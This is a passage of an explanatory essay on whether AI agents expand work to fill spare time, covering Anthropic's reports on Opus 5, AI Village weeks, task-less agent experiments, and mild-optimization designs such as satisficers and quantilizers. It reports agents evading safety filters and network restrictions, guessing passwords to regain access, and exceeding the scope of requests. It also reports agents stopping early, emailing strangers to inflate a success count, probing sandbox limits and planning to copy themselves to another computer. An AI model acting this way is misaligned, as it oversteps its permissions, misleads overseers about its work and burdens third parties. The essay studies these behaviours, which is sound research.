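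The bug fix exceeded the request but served the user's wider purpose, and many users would welcome it, which is part of the difficulty. The episode meets one of the conditions for mild instrumental convergence, since the activity served a goal, and the activity was limited in degree. But nothing suggests that Opus 5 fixed the bug because it had budget to spare, or that it would have done less with a smaller budget.

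Training is a plausible cause. Developers often grade coding tasks with automated tests. An unrequested fix may turn a failure into a pass, and it usually doesn't lower the grade if it was unnecessary. Anthropic notes that this episode earned no reward, so training doesn't always encourage the behavior, but it may have rewarded the habit often enough in other episodes to instill it.

As a remedy, Anthropic's guide suggests explicitly telling the model to "deliver what was asked, at the scope intended", to mention a better approach in a sentence if it sees one, and then to carry on with the original task. The suggested wording also tells the model to finish the whole job. An instruction that only discouraged extra work could easily make it do too little.

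Opus 5 also hands work to other agents more readily than earlier models. This helps on large jobs with independent parts but multiplies the time and cost of small ones. The guide recommends that developers limit how many agents the model can launch and tell it not to use them to double-check its own work. This delegation is the behavior reported in these agents that is closest to that of Parkinson's officials, who acquired subordinates whether or not there was more to do.

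In a few cases, agents went beyond doing extra work and sought extra access. Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Opus 5 and found the model trying to get around safety filters or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs examined. In a rarer kind of case, a service accidentally logged out an intermediate version of the model, which tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. The company concluded that the model made these attempts to complete the user's task, not to pursue a separate goal.

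Instrumental convergence predicts this sort of behavior, since access is useful for many tasks. But in each case Anthropic describes, the model did this because something was blocking its assigned task. An agent that has finished its task and has time left faces no such obstacle, so we can learn little from these incidents about what it would do.

### Stopping while work remains

Opus 5 sometimes did too little as well as too much. Outside users reported that it sometimes investigated a request too lightly or didn't complete all of the instructions. In training, it sometimes submitted programs without running them. Before one submission, it decided to check an example "quickly mentally" and then wrote "trust".

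Both faults persist in newer models. Anthropic's general guide lists the behaviors developers most need to know about in each model. The list includes early stopping (ending work while the task is unfinished and budget remains) for Claude Haiku 5.5, initiative and scope for Claude Sonnet 5.5, and finishing long tasks for Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* covers both task completion and scope. The guides give advice on these topics without rates, so they don't show which fault is more common, but developers evidently have to guard against both.

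Other companies' models stop early too. PostTrainBench gives an agent a fixed amount of time to improve a small language model, so an agent that stops early loses a chance to score higher. According to a leaderboard note quoted in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, someone manually told GPT-5.5 to continue whenever it stopped before its time was up. Its score doesn't show what it would have achieved if left alone.

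A single trait such as diligence or laziness can't easily explain why one model re-verifies finished answers and also submits untested programs. More likely, the model is poor at telling when a task is complete, and the kind of task determines whether it does too much or too little. A biology project always has more to check, whereas a programming exercise has an obvious place to submit an answer, and the model may have learned that a quick submission usually passes.

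### Time, completion and the loop

An agent could stop at the wrong moment because it misjudges how much it can do in the time left, because it misjudges whether the work is finished, or because the software around it controls when it stops.

The two research agents could see the clock and checked it often, but the researchers suspect that they didn't know how much they could do in the time they had. Models learn about work from human accounts, in which revising a paper takes days, but an agent can read and edit a paper hundreds of times in a few hours. This would explain why one agent scheduled 42 hours for exploration and moved on after five, but not why it didn't make a new plan when it saw that it was far ahead of schedule.

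The agents also judged poorly when their papers were finished, though they had plenty of feedback. Their own reviewer never accepted either paper, but it mostly returned a "Weak Reject" where the human experts were much harsher. One outside reviewing tool, more lenient than the others, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited it in their final reports. The agents usually answered serious criticism by qualifying their claims, which made the papers more defensible but no better. The assignment required a paper and gave them no way to report that they had found nothing worth publishing.

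The loop that restarts an agent may matter more than either kind of judgment. The software kept prompting the program-repair agents to try again, so they used up their tokens on bugs they couldn't fix. GPT-5.6 Sol used its whole allowance with a loop restarting it, while GPT-5.5 needed a person to restart it. In such cases, how long an agent works on a task partly reflects someone else's decision about when it may stop.

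Developers can make that decision explicitly. OpenAI advises GPT-5.5 users to define success criteria and stopping rules, especially for long tasks that involve many tools. For the shop's agent, a rule might be to stop once two independent methods give the same monthly totals. Anthropic's software also lets developers set a maximum cost in dollars. This limits the owner's spending, but it can end a run that was about to succeed, as the program-repair experiment showed.

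A better experiment would vary these causes separately. Researchers could give the same agent the same task several times, always with more budget than it needed, and change only whether it could see the clock, whether it had a reliable test for completion, or whether the software restarted it after it stopped. If the surplus work disappeared once the agent had a reliable test, the problem would be that it judged completion poorly. If the agent kept working after passing the test, with nothing restarting it, the case for a deeper tendency to fill spare time would be much stronger.

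## What language models do when they have no task

Everything an agent does without a task is surplus. In several experiments since 2025, agents with no task were nearly always busy, but most of them ran in a loop that gave them no way to stop. These experiments may therefore not be as simple a test of whether agents fill spare time as they seem.

### Ten cycles without a task

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six models three times each. The prompt told each agent that it had "no external task" and could do what it wanted. The agent could save notes to a memory and message a human operator, who normally wrote only to reply. It had no tools that acted on the outside world. After each response, the software started the agent again with its full history, for ten cycles.

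Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns. In one, seven agents built projects. For example, an o3 agent studied how ants find food and designed a search algorithm that adds repellent trails to the usual attractive ones. It wrote a program to test the algorithm, couldn't run it, and found four bugs by working through the code.

Four agents ran experiments on their own thinking. A Gemini agent predicted that it would start its next cycle by messaging the operator. When it read its notes instead, it revised the experiment to predict only the type of action. The other seven theorized about their own nature. One Opus agent started with the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after every plank has been replaced, and moved on to theories of its own consciousness.

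| Model | Built projects | Tested its own thinking | Theorized about itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Three models each showed only one pattern, but three runs per model is a small sample. Szeider also set the temperature, which controls how random the output is, between 0 and 0.2, making repeated runs more alike. But Grok 4 ran at 0 and still showed all three patterns, so low randomness can't fully explain the consistency.

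In the lecture *What Do LLMs Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2026) said that whatever emerged in these runs came from the model. That is plausible for the choice of topics such as ants or the Ship of Theseus, but less so for the activity itself. The prompt described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and required it to "proactively choose what to explore", so an agent that did nothing would have been disobeying instructions.

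The lecture also covers a later experiment on whether models describe their own states reliably. Four models had to submit data that the software always rejected, and they rated how unpleasant this was on a seven-point scale. A tool described as restoring the model's equilibrium lowered the ratings by 1.17 points on average, even though it did nothing. So an agent's statement that curiosity drew it to a topic isn't good evidence of why it kept working.

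### Familiar projects and forgotten ones

Agents that can write and run code tend to choose familiar exercises. In *Agents (or Humans) in Goal-Directed and Goalless Environments*, Ou (2026) gave coding agents a clean computer and had them set their own goals for 42 rounds. Claude always built Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which cells live or die by simple rules, and OpenAI's Codex always built a to-do list app, a standard beginner's project. Ou restarted the experiment several times, and the themes never changed.

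*LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool, 2025), a NeurIPS workshop paper, reports the same tendency in a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B. Nachkov and colleagues had the model propose a task, solve it and save a summary for the next run. The model chose to write a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and several programs that test for square numbers. The researchers point out that such tasks are common in training data.

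The agent also sometimes set itself the same task in the next run, because it hadn't recorded doing it or had saved the result without the task. Encouraging it to save the task, the action and the outcome together produced the most variety. This differs from the broom in the cauldron story, which repeats its work because it can't be certain that it has finished.

Another of Ou's experiments comes closer to Parkinson's law. Four agents worked on a piece of software for a week, and one of them proposed new goals after every round. The early changes were substantial, but later ones included renaming a variable and guarding against a condition that would never occur. Since that agent's job was to propose more work, the changes may have become trivial only because it had run out of good ideas.

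### Free weeks in the AI Village

The AI Village, a project of the research group AI Digest, gives each agent a computer, internet access and an email account, and puts the agents in a group chat. The organizers usually set a goal, but in some weeks they let the agents choose. AI Digest publishes summaries written by Claude models and warns that they may contain inaccuracies. The August 2025 summary contains one, since it reports that Claude Opus 4 made a 512 tile in the puzzle game 2048 and then describes a later 128 tile, which is worth less, as the model's first.

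Nobody measured how much of the agents' work in these weeks was useful. According to the same summary, AI Digest's *Pursue whatever you'd like to*, the agents spent most of the August week documenting supposed bugs in their computers. The organizers thought nearly all of these were the agents' own mistakes, such as clicking in the wrong place. OpenAI's o3 spent days looking for a spreadsheet that the administrators said had never existed. The most productive agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrote an eight-article newsletter.

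In October, the organizer Adam Binksmith asked the agents to avoid documents, spreadsheets and bug reports. AI Digest's *Choose your own goal!* (2025) describes a more varied week, with six pieces of computer-generated art and a news digest, but also long struggles with websites and text editors. In December, agents were again reporting supposed bugs. According to AI Digest's *Each agent* (2025), two Gemini agents had begun an "Atlas of Friction" but dropped it as soon as Binksmith told them that most of the problems were their own errors. Other agents built an activity dashboard and wrote an 11,000-word guide to managing memory.

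In February 2026 the agents mostly wrote about the Village itself. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced 52 essays on the problems of groups of agents, and said in the last one that it hadn't read most of the series. Together the agents expanded a log of the Village's history to 487 events, which took most of a day's productive capacity, according to AI Digest's second summary of that week. AI Digest's *Pick your own goal* (2026) reports that the organizers' opening message urged the agents "not to sleep, wait, or monitor" and to keep performing actions, so what looks like work expanding to fill the time may have been a response to instructions.

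In the October week, Binksmith repeatedly told the agents to stop waiting around, which he wouldn't have needed to do if they had a strong drive to act. Tekofsky, one of the organizers, reports in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that even the better agents of late 2025 often became less effective after finishing the most obvious tasks. The Village has only one copy of each model, and each copy's memory builds up over months, so an agent's habits may come from its own history as much as from its model.

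### An email to Rob Pike

On Christmas Day 2025, Claude Opus 4.5, one of the Village's agents, emailed Rob Pike, co-creator of the programming language Go, to thank him for his contributions to computing. Pike responded publicly and furiously. The agents had a goal that week, although the incident might look like an idle agent finding something to do. According to AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), the organizers told them to do "as many (and as wonderful!) acts of kindness as you can". An act would count only if the agents got confirmation that the recipient appreciated it.

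In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, Willison (2025) reconstructed the events from the project's logs. Opus found Pike's address in the public records of a code change. After sending the email, it checked that its Sent folder had gone from 58 to 59 messages, declared the act complete and began looking for its next recipient. By the end of that day, the agents had counted 157 acts. The model-written summary includes only one confirmed positive response.

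The goal had no upper limit, so the agents could never finish. The requirement for confirmation should have restrained them, since an unwanted email counted for nothing, but they counted the emails they sent, which was easier to check. After two other well-known programmers also complained, Binksmith banned unsolicited email, and the agents complied. Their behavior is better evidence of how agents with an unlimited goal can bother strangers than of what agents do with spare time.

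### Agents that could stop

A language model produces text whenever software calls it. If the software keeps calling it regardless of what it writes, as Szeider's software did, the model can't be idle and can only write something more or less interesting. The models in BioBlue couldn't end a run either.

Calling an agent repeatedly also makes a weak tendency look strong. Suppose an agent waits 95% of the time when the software wakes it, and starts a project the other 5%. The chance that it starts at least one project in k wake-ups is

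1 − 0.95^k

The probability that the agent has started something at least once is 40% after 10 wake-ups and over 99% after 100. An observer who looked only at this measure would conclude that the agent always starts something.

In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave ten models access to folders of invented public-service records, such as a city's budget proposals, for up to 50 turns per run. The agents could read and write files, run simple programs, or end the run by calling an action named "finish". The open-ended prompts were "Do what you want.", "You have no assigned task." and "Explore the environment and decide what to do."

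In 80.3% of the 1,800 open-ended runs, the agent wrote no file and continued until it reached the turn or time limit. Kozachek and Srivastava call these runs "idle", although the agents were busy, mostly reading and rereading files. In only 2.7% of runs, the agent read at least five of the records and then finished without writing anything. In some other runs, the agent finished after writing a file.

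Another prompt, "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing", gave similar results. Agents called "finish" in about 16% of these 600 runs. Apertus-8B did so in 90% of its runs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 57%, but none of the other eight models exceeded 7%.

The agents were able to stop. When Kozachek and Srivastava asked for a short summary of the files, 84% of runs finished, after 16 turns on average. GPT-4.1-mini typically finished within a few turns, but when left to decide for itself, it could keep working through the records for all 50 turns.

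This is the best evidence so far that some models keep going when nothing forces them to, but it doesn't show that they have a drive to act. An agent may take "finish" to mean that it has completed its task, which it can't truthfully say if it has no task. In 32.4% of the open-ended runs, the agent stated that it needed an instruction, and it had no way to ask for one. Endless rereading also looks more like being stuck than like pursuing something. Most of the models tested were small, or old by late 2026.

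Agents often keep acting when their task description is missing, even if they can ask a question instead. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, took agents' records from partway through a task, replaced the task description with "xxxx", and let the model act or ask a question. GPT-5.6 Sol acted in 81% of its responses in a simulated household, 37% in a simulated science lab and 95% in an online shop. In the household, it acted 99.7% of the time when the situation suggested a next step, such as putting down an object it was holding, and 28.9% of the time when it still had a choice to make. A half-finished task may therefore be enough to keep a model working without a task description.

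Agents can also wait by default. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks. The software woke each agent on a schedule, and the agents had a tool for waiting. Early on, the first agent woke dozens of times a night only to go back to sleep, which used up most of its daily budget.

The agents started few conversations until Masumori and colleagues changed the instructions. The original instructions described the agent as a personal assistant and told it not to pursue survival or resources and to stay silent when idle. The new instructions described it as "artificial life, living in the real world". The number of unprompted messages then rose steeply. Other parts of the system were also changing, so the new wording may not fully explain the increase, but instructions plausibly had a large effect on how active the agents were.

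### Separating a drive from a forced reply

A better experiment would give an agent no task and three equally prominent options: do something, ask the user a question, or end the run. Researchers would tell the agent in the prompt that all three are acceptable, and choosing to end the run would stop it. They would first give the agent a short task to confirm that it can end a run. They would then run the same agent with the same prompt in a loop that restarts it every time it tries to stop.

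If the agent usually stops when it can but builds projects when the loop restarts it, the loop is causing the activity. If it keeps working when it could stop, being forced to reply can't be the reason. Researchers would still have to vary the prompt's wording and start with an empty workspace, so that neither the prompt nor unfinished work suggests a next step. They should also report how often the agent acts per wake-up. Even if the agent stays active under these conditions, the activity could still be a habit from training.

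### Whether agents with no task gathered resources

None of these experiments found agents without a task accumulating resources for later use. In Szeider's 18 runs, no agent asked for more capabilities or tried to continue beyond its session. These agents had little to acquire, though they could have asked the operator for more.

Kozachek and Srivastava found that agents attempted to test the limits of their environment in 0.7% of all turns. In most of these attempts, agents reasoned about software they weren't allowed to load. Under the open-ended prompts, agents averaged 0.34 attempts per run in the folders of records and 0.87 in a nearly empty workspace, so having nothing to work on might encourage them to test the environment's limits. But the rate also depends on the prompt's wording. In a small test in the nearly empty workspace, rephrasing the prompt cut one model's rate from about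 three attempts per run to almost none.

The OpenLife agents looked for money, and one earned $5 by selling a book of its essays. They also planned how to move an encrypted copy of an agent to another computer if its own failed. Both behaviors fit Bostrom's list of convergent goals, but survival was close to being the agents' assigned task, because the researchers had designed them to keep themselves going and they would stop operating when their budget ran out. Masumori and colleagues saw no attempt to seize resources or escape containment, though people monitored the agents and could shut any of them down.

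## Designs for agents that do enough and stop

When an agent keeps busy because of its prompt or its loop, developers can change the prompt or the loop. That wouldn't help with an agent that continues because one more step always scores slightly higher than stopping. Researchers have proposed changing how such an agent chooses its actions. Most of the proposals concern hypothetical AI systems far more capable than today's, and the tests have been small simulations. Still, some of the ideas resemble methods that developers already use with language models.

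### Painting one car pink

Mild optimization means pursuing a goal well enough without searching for the most extreme way to achieve it. In Arbital's article on the subject, Yudkowsky gives the example of a powerful AI asked to paint one car pink. A mild optimizer paints the car and stops, without trying to improve the twentieth decimal place of its score.

A goal with a maximum score doesn't limit an agent's effort. A maximizer that gets full credit for one pink car will keep working to become more certain that it has one, like the broom in "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" that keeps pouring water into a full cauldron.

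A low-impact agent told to paint a car tries to change as little else as possible, but it isn't necessarily mild. Suppose its designers measure impact by comparing photographs of the street before and after the job. An agent that searches hard for the lowest possible reading might discover that altering the photographs lowers it more than painting carefully does. A mild agent would accept a fairly low reading and be less likely to find this flaw. But mildness alone isn't safe, because a plan that is easy to find can still have enormous effects. Arbital therefore recommends combining mild optimization, low impact and a small goal that the agent can clearly achieve.

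Some of the designs below limit an agent's effort, meaning the time and computing power it uses. Others limit its impact on the rest of the world, or how far it searches for the highest-scoring option. Limiting one of these may not limit the others, since an agent can search very little and still do great damage, or work for days on a plan that changes almost nothing.

Goodhart's law gives a reason to limit search even for an agent that would never check its work twice. The law holds that a measure tends to stop tracking what people care about once someone pushes hard to raise it. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, apply this to general-purpose AI. They argue that a trained model never exactly satisfies the objective its developers wrote down, because its size, data and training time are finite, and that the written objective never exactly captures what the developers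 want. Moderate optimization may still serve them well, but strong optimization can make the real outcome worse, and nobody can tell beforehand at what point that will happen. They conclude that developers need a principled limit on how far they optimize such systems.

This argument is more about training than about the choices of a finished agent. It also holds only if the written objective differs from the real one in a harmful way, which Maier and colleagues consider the plausible default but don't prove.

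### Satisficers

Arbital's alternative design for the broom was a satisficer, an agent that may carry out any policy with an expected utility of at least 0.95. If the shop's agent is 90% sure its table is correct after one check and 99% sure after two, it can stop after the second.

A satisficer accepts any plan that meets a set threshold. It can rent a thousand servers and reach 99.999999%, because that plan meets the threshold too. The rule permits stopping but doesn't require it, and gives no reason to prefer a modest plan to an extreme one. The agent's behavior therefore depends on how it chooses among acceptable plans, which the definition leaves open. If it carries out the first acceptable plan it finds, its safety depends on the order in which it considers plans.

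Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, points out that a satisficer able to modify itself has an easy way to meet its threshold, which is to turn itself into a maximizer. In general,

E(U, if an agent maximizes U) ≥ E(U, if the same agent only satisfices U)

because a maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected utility and a satisficer sometimes makes another. The exception is when others punish an agent for being a maximizer. If working out a good plan is hard and rewriting itself is easy, the satisficer may rewrite itself and leave the planning to the maximizer it becomes.

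A reader of the post, BruceyB, gave an example in which a satisficer's only acceptable plan is to rewrite itself as a maximizer. Sally is a satisficer who wants at least 9 paperclips on average. On a game show, she tosses a coin. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, then 10 if she turns down the 9. Sally knows she would accept the 9 because it meets her threshold, so before the toss she expects (8 + 9) / 2 = 8.5, which is too low. As a maximizer she would turn down the 9 and expect (8 + 10) / 2 = 9, so she rewrites herself as one.

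Sally wouldn't need to do this if she could commit to a whole plan, including turning down the 9. She would then act like a maximizer in this game, where only the best plan is good enough, but could still take an easy option in other games. When a satisficer already expects to meet its threshold, it gains nothing by changing. Armstrong's title is therefore too strong as a general claim. A satisficer wouldn't object to becoming a maximizer, but it often has no wish to become one.

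Arbital calls satisficing reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable. A way of deciding is reflectively consistent if an agent using it would approve of continuing to use it, and reflectively stable if the agent would also reject the alternatives. A satisficer is equally content to build another satisficer or a maximizer.

This matters even if the agent doesn't rewrite itself, because the shop's agent could launch a helper and tell it to make the table as accurate as possible. Arbital notes that many ordinary steps in a program create a similar chance to maximize, since picking the top-ranked option is as easy as picking a random good one. The risk would be small for a system that follows fixed satisficing procedures and builds nothing more complicated than a pocket calculator, but coding agents are meant to build more complicated things.

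A threshold on an average can also be met by a plan that is very unlikely to work. A plan with a 10^-100 chance of producing 10^101 paperclips yields 10 on average, so it would satisfy Sally even though she would almost certainly get none. Counting only the first nine paperclips removes this problem, but an agent that maximizes the capped count would again keep checking forever that it has nine.

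Requiring the agent to stay above its threshold makes matters worse. A commenter on Armstrong's post points out that such an agent would blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it reached the threshold, since its estimate can't fall if it receives no new information.

Satisficing thus permits low effort but doesn't limit effort, impact or search. Outside software can turn the same rule into a real limit. PUMA, for example, ends a model's reasoning once the model is confident enough of a repeated answer. Because the software applies the rule, the model can't decide to do more once it has been stopped. However, the result is only as good as the confidence estimate.

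### Aiming for a target

Jobst Heitzig, a researcher at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and his colleagues have developed agents that aim for a target, called an aspiration, instead of a minimum. In the simplest version, described in *Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* (2024), the agent has to make the expected total of some quantity equal to a given number. The quantity might be something where more isn't always better, such as apples bought or the temperature of a room.

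Hitting an average isn't safe in itself. An agent told to restore the average temperature of a pre-industrial climate could toss a suitably weighted coin and cause either an ice age or a runaway greenhouse effect. The algorithm tries to avoid such extremes by choosing intermediate actions and passing the target from one step to the next:

1. For every situation and every action, the agent calculates the lowest and highest totals it could achieve on average from there.
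2. It gives each available action a target of its own. This is the current target if the action can achieve it, and otherwise the nearest total that the action can achieve.
3. It picks one action whose target is no higher than the current one and another whose target is no lower. It chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make the average equal the current target.
4. After acting, it sets a new target at the same relative position within the range that is now achievable. If the old target was a quarter of the way up its range, so is the new one.

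In the example from *Aspiration-based designs 2*, a household robot has to buy 2.5 apples on average. The market sells apples in packs of three, and the robot can buy one pack or two. It can walk there, take public transport, or stay at home. Walking always gets it there before closing time, but public transport does so only two times out of three.

| Action | Lowest average | Highest average | Target for this action |
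|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Public transport | 2 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the robot considers walking and staying at home, it walks with a probability of 5/6 and buys one pack, for an average of 5/6 × 3 = 2.5 apples. If it considers public transport, it can take it every time, because that action can give any average from 2 to 4 apples. The target of 2.5 is a quarter of the way along that range. At the market the range is 3 to 6, so the new target is 3.75, and the robot buys two packs with a probability of 1/4 and one pack otherwise. Since it reaches the market two thirds of the time, its average is 2/3 × 3.75 = 2.5.

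If the robot takes public transport, it gets no apples a third of the time, three half of the time and six a sixth of the time. That averages 2.5 apples, though it never brings home exactly 2.5. A household that sends it out every week can accept this because the errors average out. But the shop's owner needs one correct table, and a good average over many tables wouldn't make up for an error in that one.

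An exact target also makes little sense for a goal that is either achieved or not. If the owner wanted the table to have a 95% chance of being right, and the agent already had one that was 99% likely to be right, the agent would have to hand over a deliberately wrong table about 4% of the time to bring the chance down to 95%. A target range, here 95% to 100%, avoids this problem and makes the agent a satisficer from the start.

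Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, extended the method to ranges and to several quantities at once. One of their examples is buying ten apples or oranges, in any mixture, for at most a euro each. The shop's owner could likewise ask for a table that is at least 95% likely to be right and costs no more than $2 to produce. The $2 cap would limit effort directly, but it would apply only to the average cost, so the agent could spend $200 on one job in a hundred and nothing on the others.

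With d quantities, the agent first finds d + 1 reference policies whose average results surround a point in the target range. For two quantities, these results form the corners of a triangle, and the agent can aim for any point inside it by mixing actions in the right proportions. At each step, the agent picks one action freely, gives it as much probability as the target allows, and adds other actions only as corrections.

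The design is interesting for safety because many policies can meet a target, so the agent can choose among them on other grounds, whereas a maximizer usually has just one best policy. Dima and colleagues suggest preferring actions that resemble what a person would do and avoiding situations from which the agent could make its surroundings very unpredictable. They warn against optimizing any such criterion as far as possible, since this would bring back the problems of maximizing, and recommend choosing partly at random. The basic algorithm doesn't limit the agent's impact, but adding suitable criteria could.

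The guarantee that the agent will meet its target assumes that it can predict how likely each outcome of an action is. In *Aspiration-based Q-learning*, Dumas and Heitzig (2023) tested agents that had to learn this. They adapted a standard form of reinforcement learning in which an agent learns to estimate the total reward that will follow each action. The results were promising on bandit problems but poor in more complex environments, such as simple grid worlds.

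Dumas and Heitzig trace the difficulty to how accurate the estimates must be. A maximizer can choose correctly even if all its estimates are far too low, because it only has to identify the best action, but an agent with a target has to predict how much reward each action will bring. In early training, the bandit agents underestimated future rewards and took the highest-reward actions to make up the shortfall they expected. They overshot their targets, then learned to avoid rewards late in each round to bring the total back down. An agent that underestimates what it will achieve can therefore behave like a maximizer for a while, even with a modest target.

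Simply subtracting each reward from the remaining target worked better in practice, but it can fail in principle. In one example, the target is 10 and the first step yields 15 half the time. The agent then needs −5 but has no way to lose points. The other half of the time it reaches exactly 10, so its average is 12.5 instead of 10.

Dima and colleagues avoid the learning problem by giving the agent a model of its environment. Their numerical tests measured only how quickly the algorithm finds its reference policies, so they don't show whether the resulting behavior is safer than a maximizer's.

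Putting a target in a language model's instructions isn't enough to make the model keep to it, as the overshooting in the BioBlue experiments showed. The model may not act on the target, whereas an aspiration-based agent calculates at every step what the target requires.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a design that limits search by tying the agent to ordinary behavior. A quantilizer picks at random from the best fraction of a trusted distribution of actions. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the idea, suggests weighting actions by how likely a person is to take them. With q as the fraction, the procedure is:

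1. Start with the base distribution D, which gives each action a its ordinary probability D(a).
2. Rank the actions by expected utility.
3. Keep the best ones until their probabilities add up to q.
4. Pick one of these at random, in proportion to its ordinary probability.

With q = 1, the agent imitates the base distribution. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximizer restricted to actions with nonzero probability in the base distribution.

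The last step divides the probability of each remaining action by q so that the total is 1 again. An action that didn't make the cut has a probability of zero. As Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, sets out, the quantilizer's probability Q(a) therefore satisfies

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

Now let c(a) be any harm that the action does, whether or not the designers thought of it, with c(a) never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

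Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a) · c(a)

so the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. If one person in a million would do something disastrous in the course of a job, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does it at most once in ten thousand jobs. A maximizer would do it every time if the disastrous action had the highest score.

The design's main attraction is that this holds even if nobody lists the possible harms. The random choice is essential. Suppose the average hidden harm in the base distribution is 0.005. An action that people take once in a billion times could then do 5 million units of harm without raising the average above that figure. An agent that always chooses its favorite action might choose this one. According to Carey, so might an agent that maximizes a weighted sum of usefulness and resemblance to human behavior.

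### Choosing the fraction

A smaller q selects actions with higher scores but weakens the limit on hidden harm. To see the balance, suppose scores in the base distribution are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best fraction q then has an average score of 1 − q/2. If the average hidden harm in the base distribution is 0.005, the result after subtracting harm is at least

1 − q/2 − 0.005/q

| Fraction kept (q) | Average score | Most hidden harm, on average | Guaranteed result |
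|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.495 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.5 | 0.495 |
| 0.001 | 0.9995 | 5 | −4.0 |

Keeping the best 10% gives the highest guarantee. Keeping the best 1% guarantees no more than imitation does, because the small gain in score comes with ten times the possible harm.

Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019) explains that this kind of guarantee is the best available when actions can be much worse than they look but not much better. If hidden harms have a fixed limit, either imitating or maximizing gives a better guarantee. If actions can be far better or far worse than they look, only pure imitation gives any guarantee, because a quantilizer might drop some ordinary action with a large hidden benefit.

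Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks, giving each agent a flawed measure of success. The quantilizers learned by imitating only the demonstrations that scored best on this measure.

| Task | Flawed measure | What the maximizer did | Quantilizers compared with imitating all demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive a car out of a valley | Distance to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill and didn't go to the finish | Somewhat worse |
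| Make a one-legged robot hop forward | How far it leans | Leaned forward and fell over | Much better with q = 0.01, little better with larger fractions |
| Play video pinball | Game score | Trapped the ball where it scores indefinitely | Somewhat worse |

Quantilizers did better than maximizers in all three tasks, but clearly better than imitation in only one. Pinball was the only task where the theory offered a guarantee, and quantilizers did no better than imitation there. Carey suggests that practice might fall short of the theory because the agents saw only a sample of the base distribution and because they imitated the best part of it imperfectly.

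### Would a quantilizer stop?

A quantilizer stops if people doing the same job would stop. People who merge twelve sales files almost never rent a thousand servers to check the result, so a quantilizer would almost never do so either. The base distribution also limits delegation. MIRI argues that a quantilizer won't hand its decisions to a maximizer if doing so is bizarre under the base distribution, which would make it more reflectively stable than a satisficer. This protection weakens as people get used to handing their work to AI agents.

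A quantilizer's limit is much less useful against everyday excess than against rare disasters. If 2% of people would tidy the owner's folders without being asked, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could do it every time, since 100 times 2% is more than 100%. Scope expansion, extra tests and one more round of checking are common among people, so the limit doesn't rule them out.

The result also depends on whether the agent quantilizes a whole plan or each decision separately. If half of people would stop after each check of the table and half would check again, the chance of twenty further checks in a row would be about one in a million. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 that chose among whole plans would check that many times in at most two cases in a million. If it instead decided after each check whether to continue, and checking again always scored slightly higher, it would never stop. After n separate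 decisions, the limit on harm is (1/q)^n times the base level, which soon becomes too high to be useful. This is a serious problem for agents built on language models, because they make a new decision in every cycle of their loop.

Taylor recognized that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (Kosoy, 2018) extended the method to decisions that unfold over many steps. Its algorithm's running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, so this kind of planning isn't fundamentally harder than ordinary maximizing. But the agent needs a complete description of its possible situations and actions, which an agent on the open internet doesn't have.

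Developers also need a source for the base distribution. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (Jermyn, 2022) considers using a model that generates the kind of plan a good person would make. The agent draws N plans from the model and carries out the one with the highest score. It can carry out a harmful plan only if the model draws it, and the chance of that is at most N times the plan's probability in a single draw, so 100 draws give the same limit as q = 0.01. Developers could build this with today's language models. How much protection the limit gives depends on how rarely the model proposes something disastrous, which is hard to measure when such proposals are very rare.

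The limit that makes a quantilizer less likely to choose a disastrous plan also makes it less likely to choose a brilliant one. If one plan in a million would solve a hard scientific problem, the same quantilizer finds it at most once in ten thousand attempts. Jermyn makes this point about quantum chemistry and suggests asking the model for the plans of an extremely capable person. That raises performance but changes the base distribution, so the designers have to trust the imagined expert's plans as much as they trusted the ordinary person's.

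The entry *Quantilization* on LessWrong, an online forum where much of this work appeared, describes quantilizers as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. A writer replying to a reader in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, also considers it an open problem how to train one. Sampling many plans from a model and keeping the best is easier, but the quantilizing then happens outside the model and doesn't restrict how the model reasons while writing each plan.

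### Penalties on thinking

Penalizing an agent for thinking limits its effort directly. The agent should then behave like the ticket player, who stops searching when another ticket costs more than it is likely to gain. Designers have to expect a very capable agent to look for ways around a penalty. Megan Kinniment's post *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* considers whether a penalty on thinking might partly protect itself.

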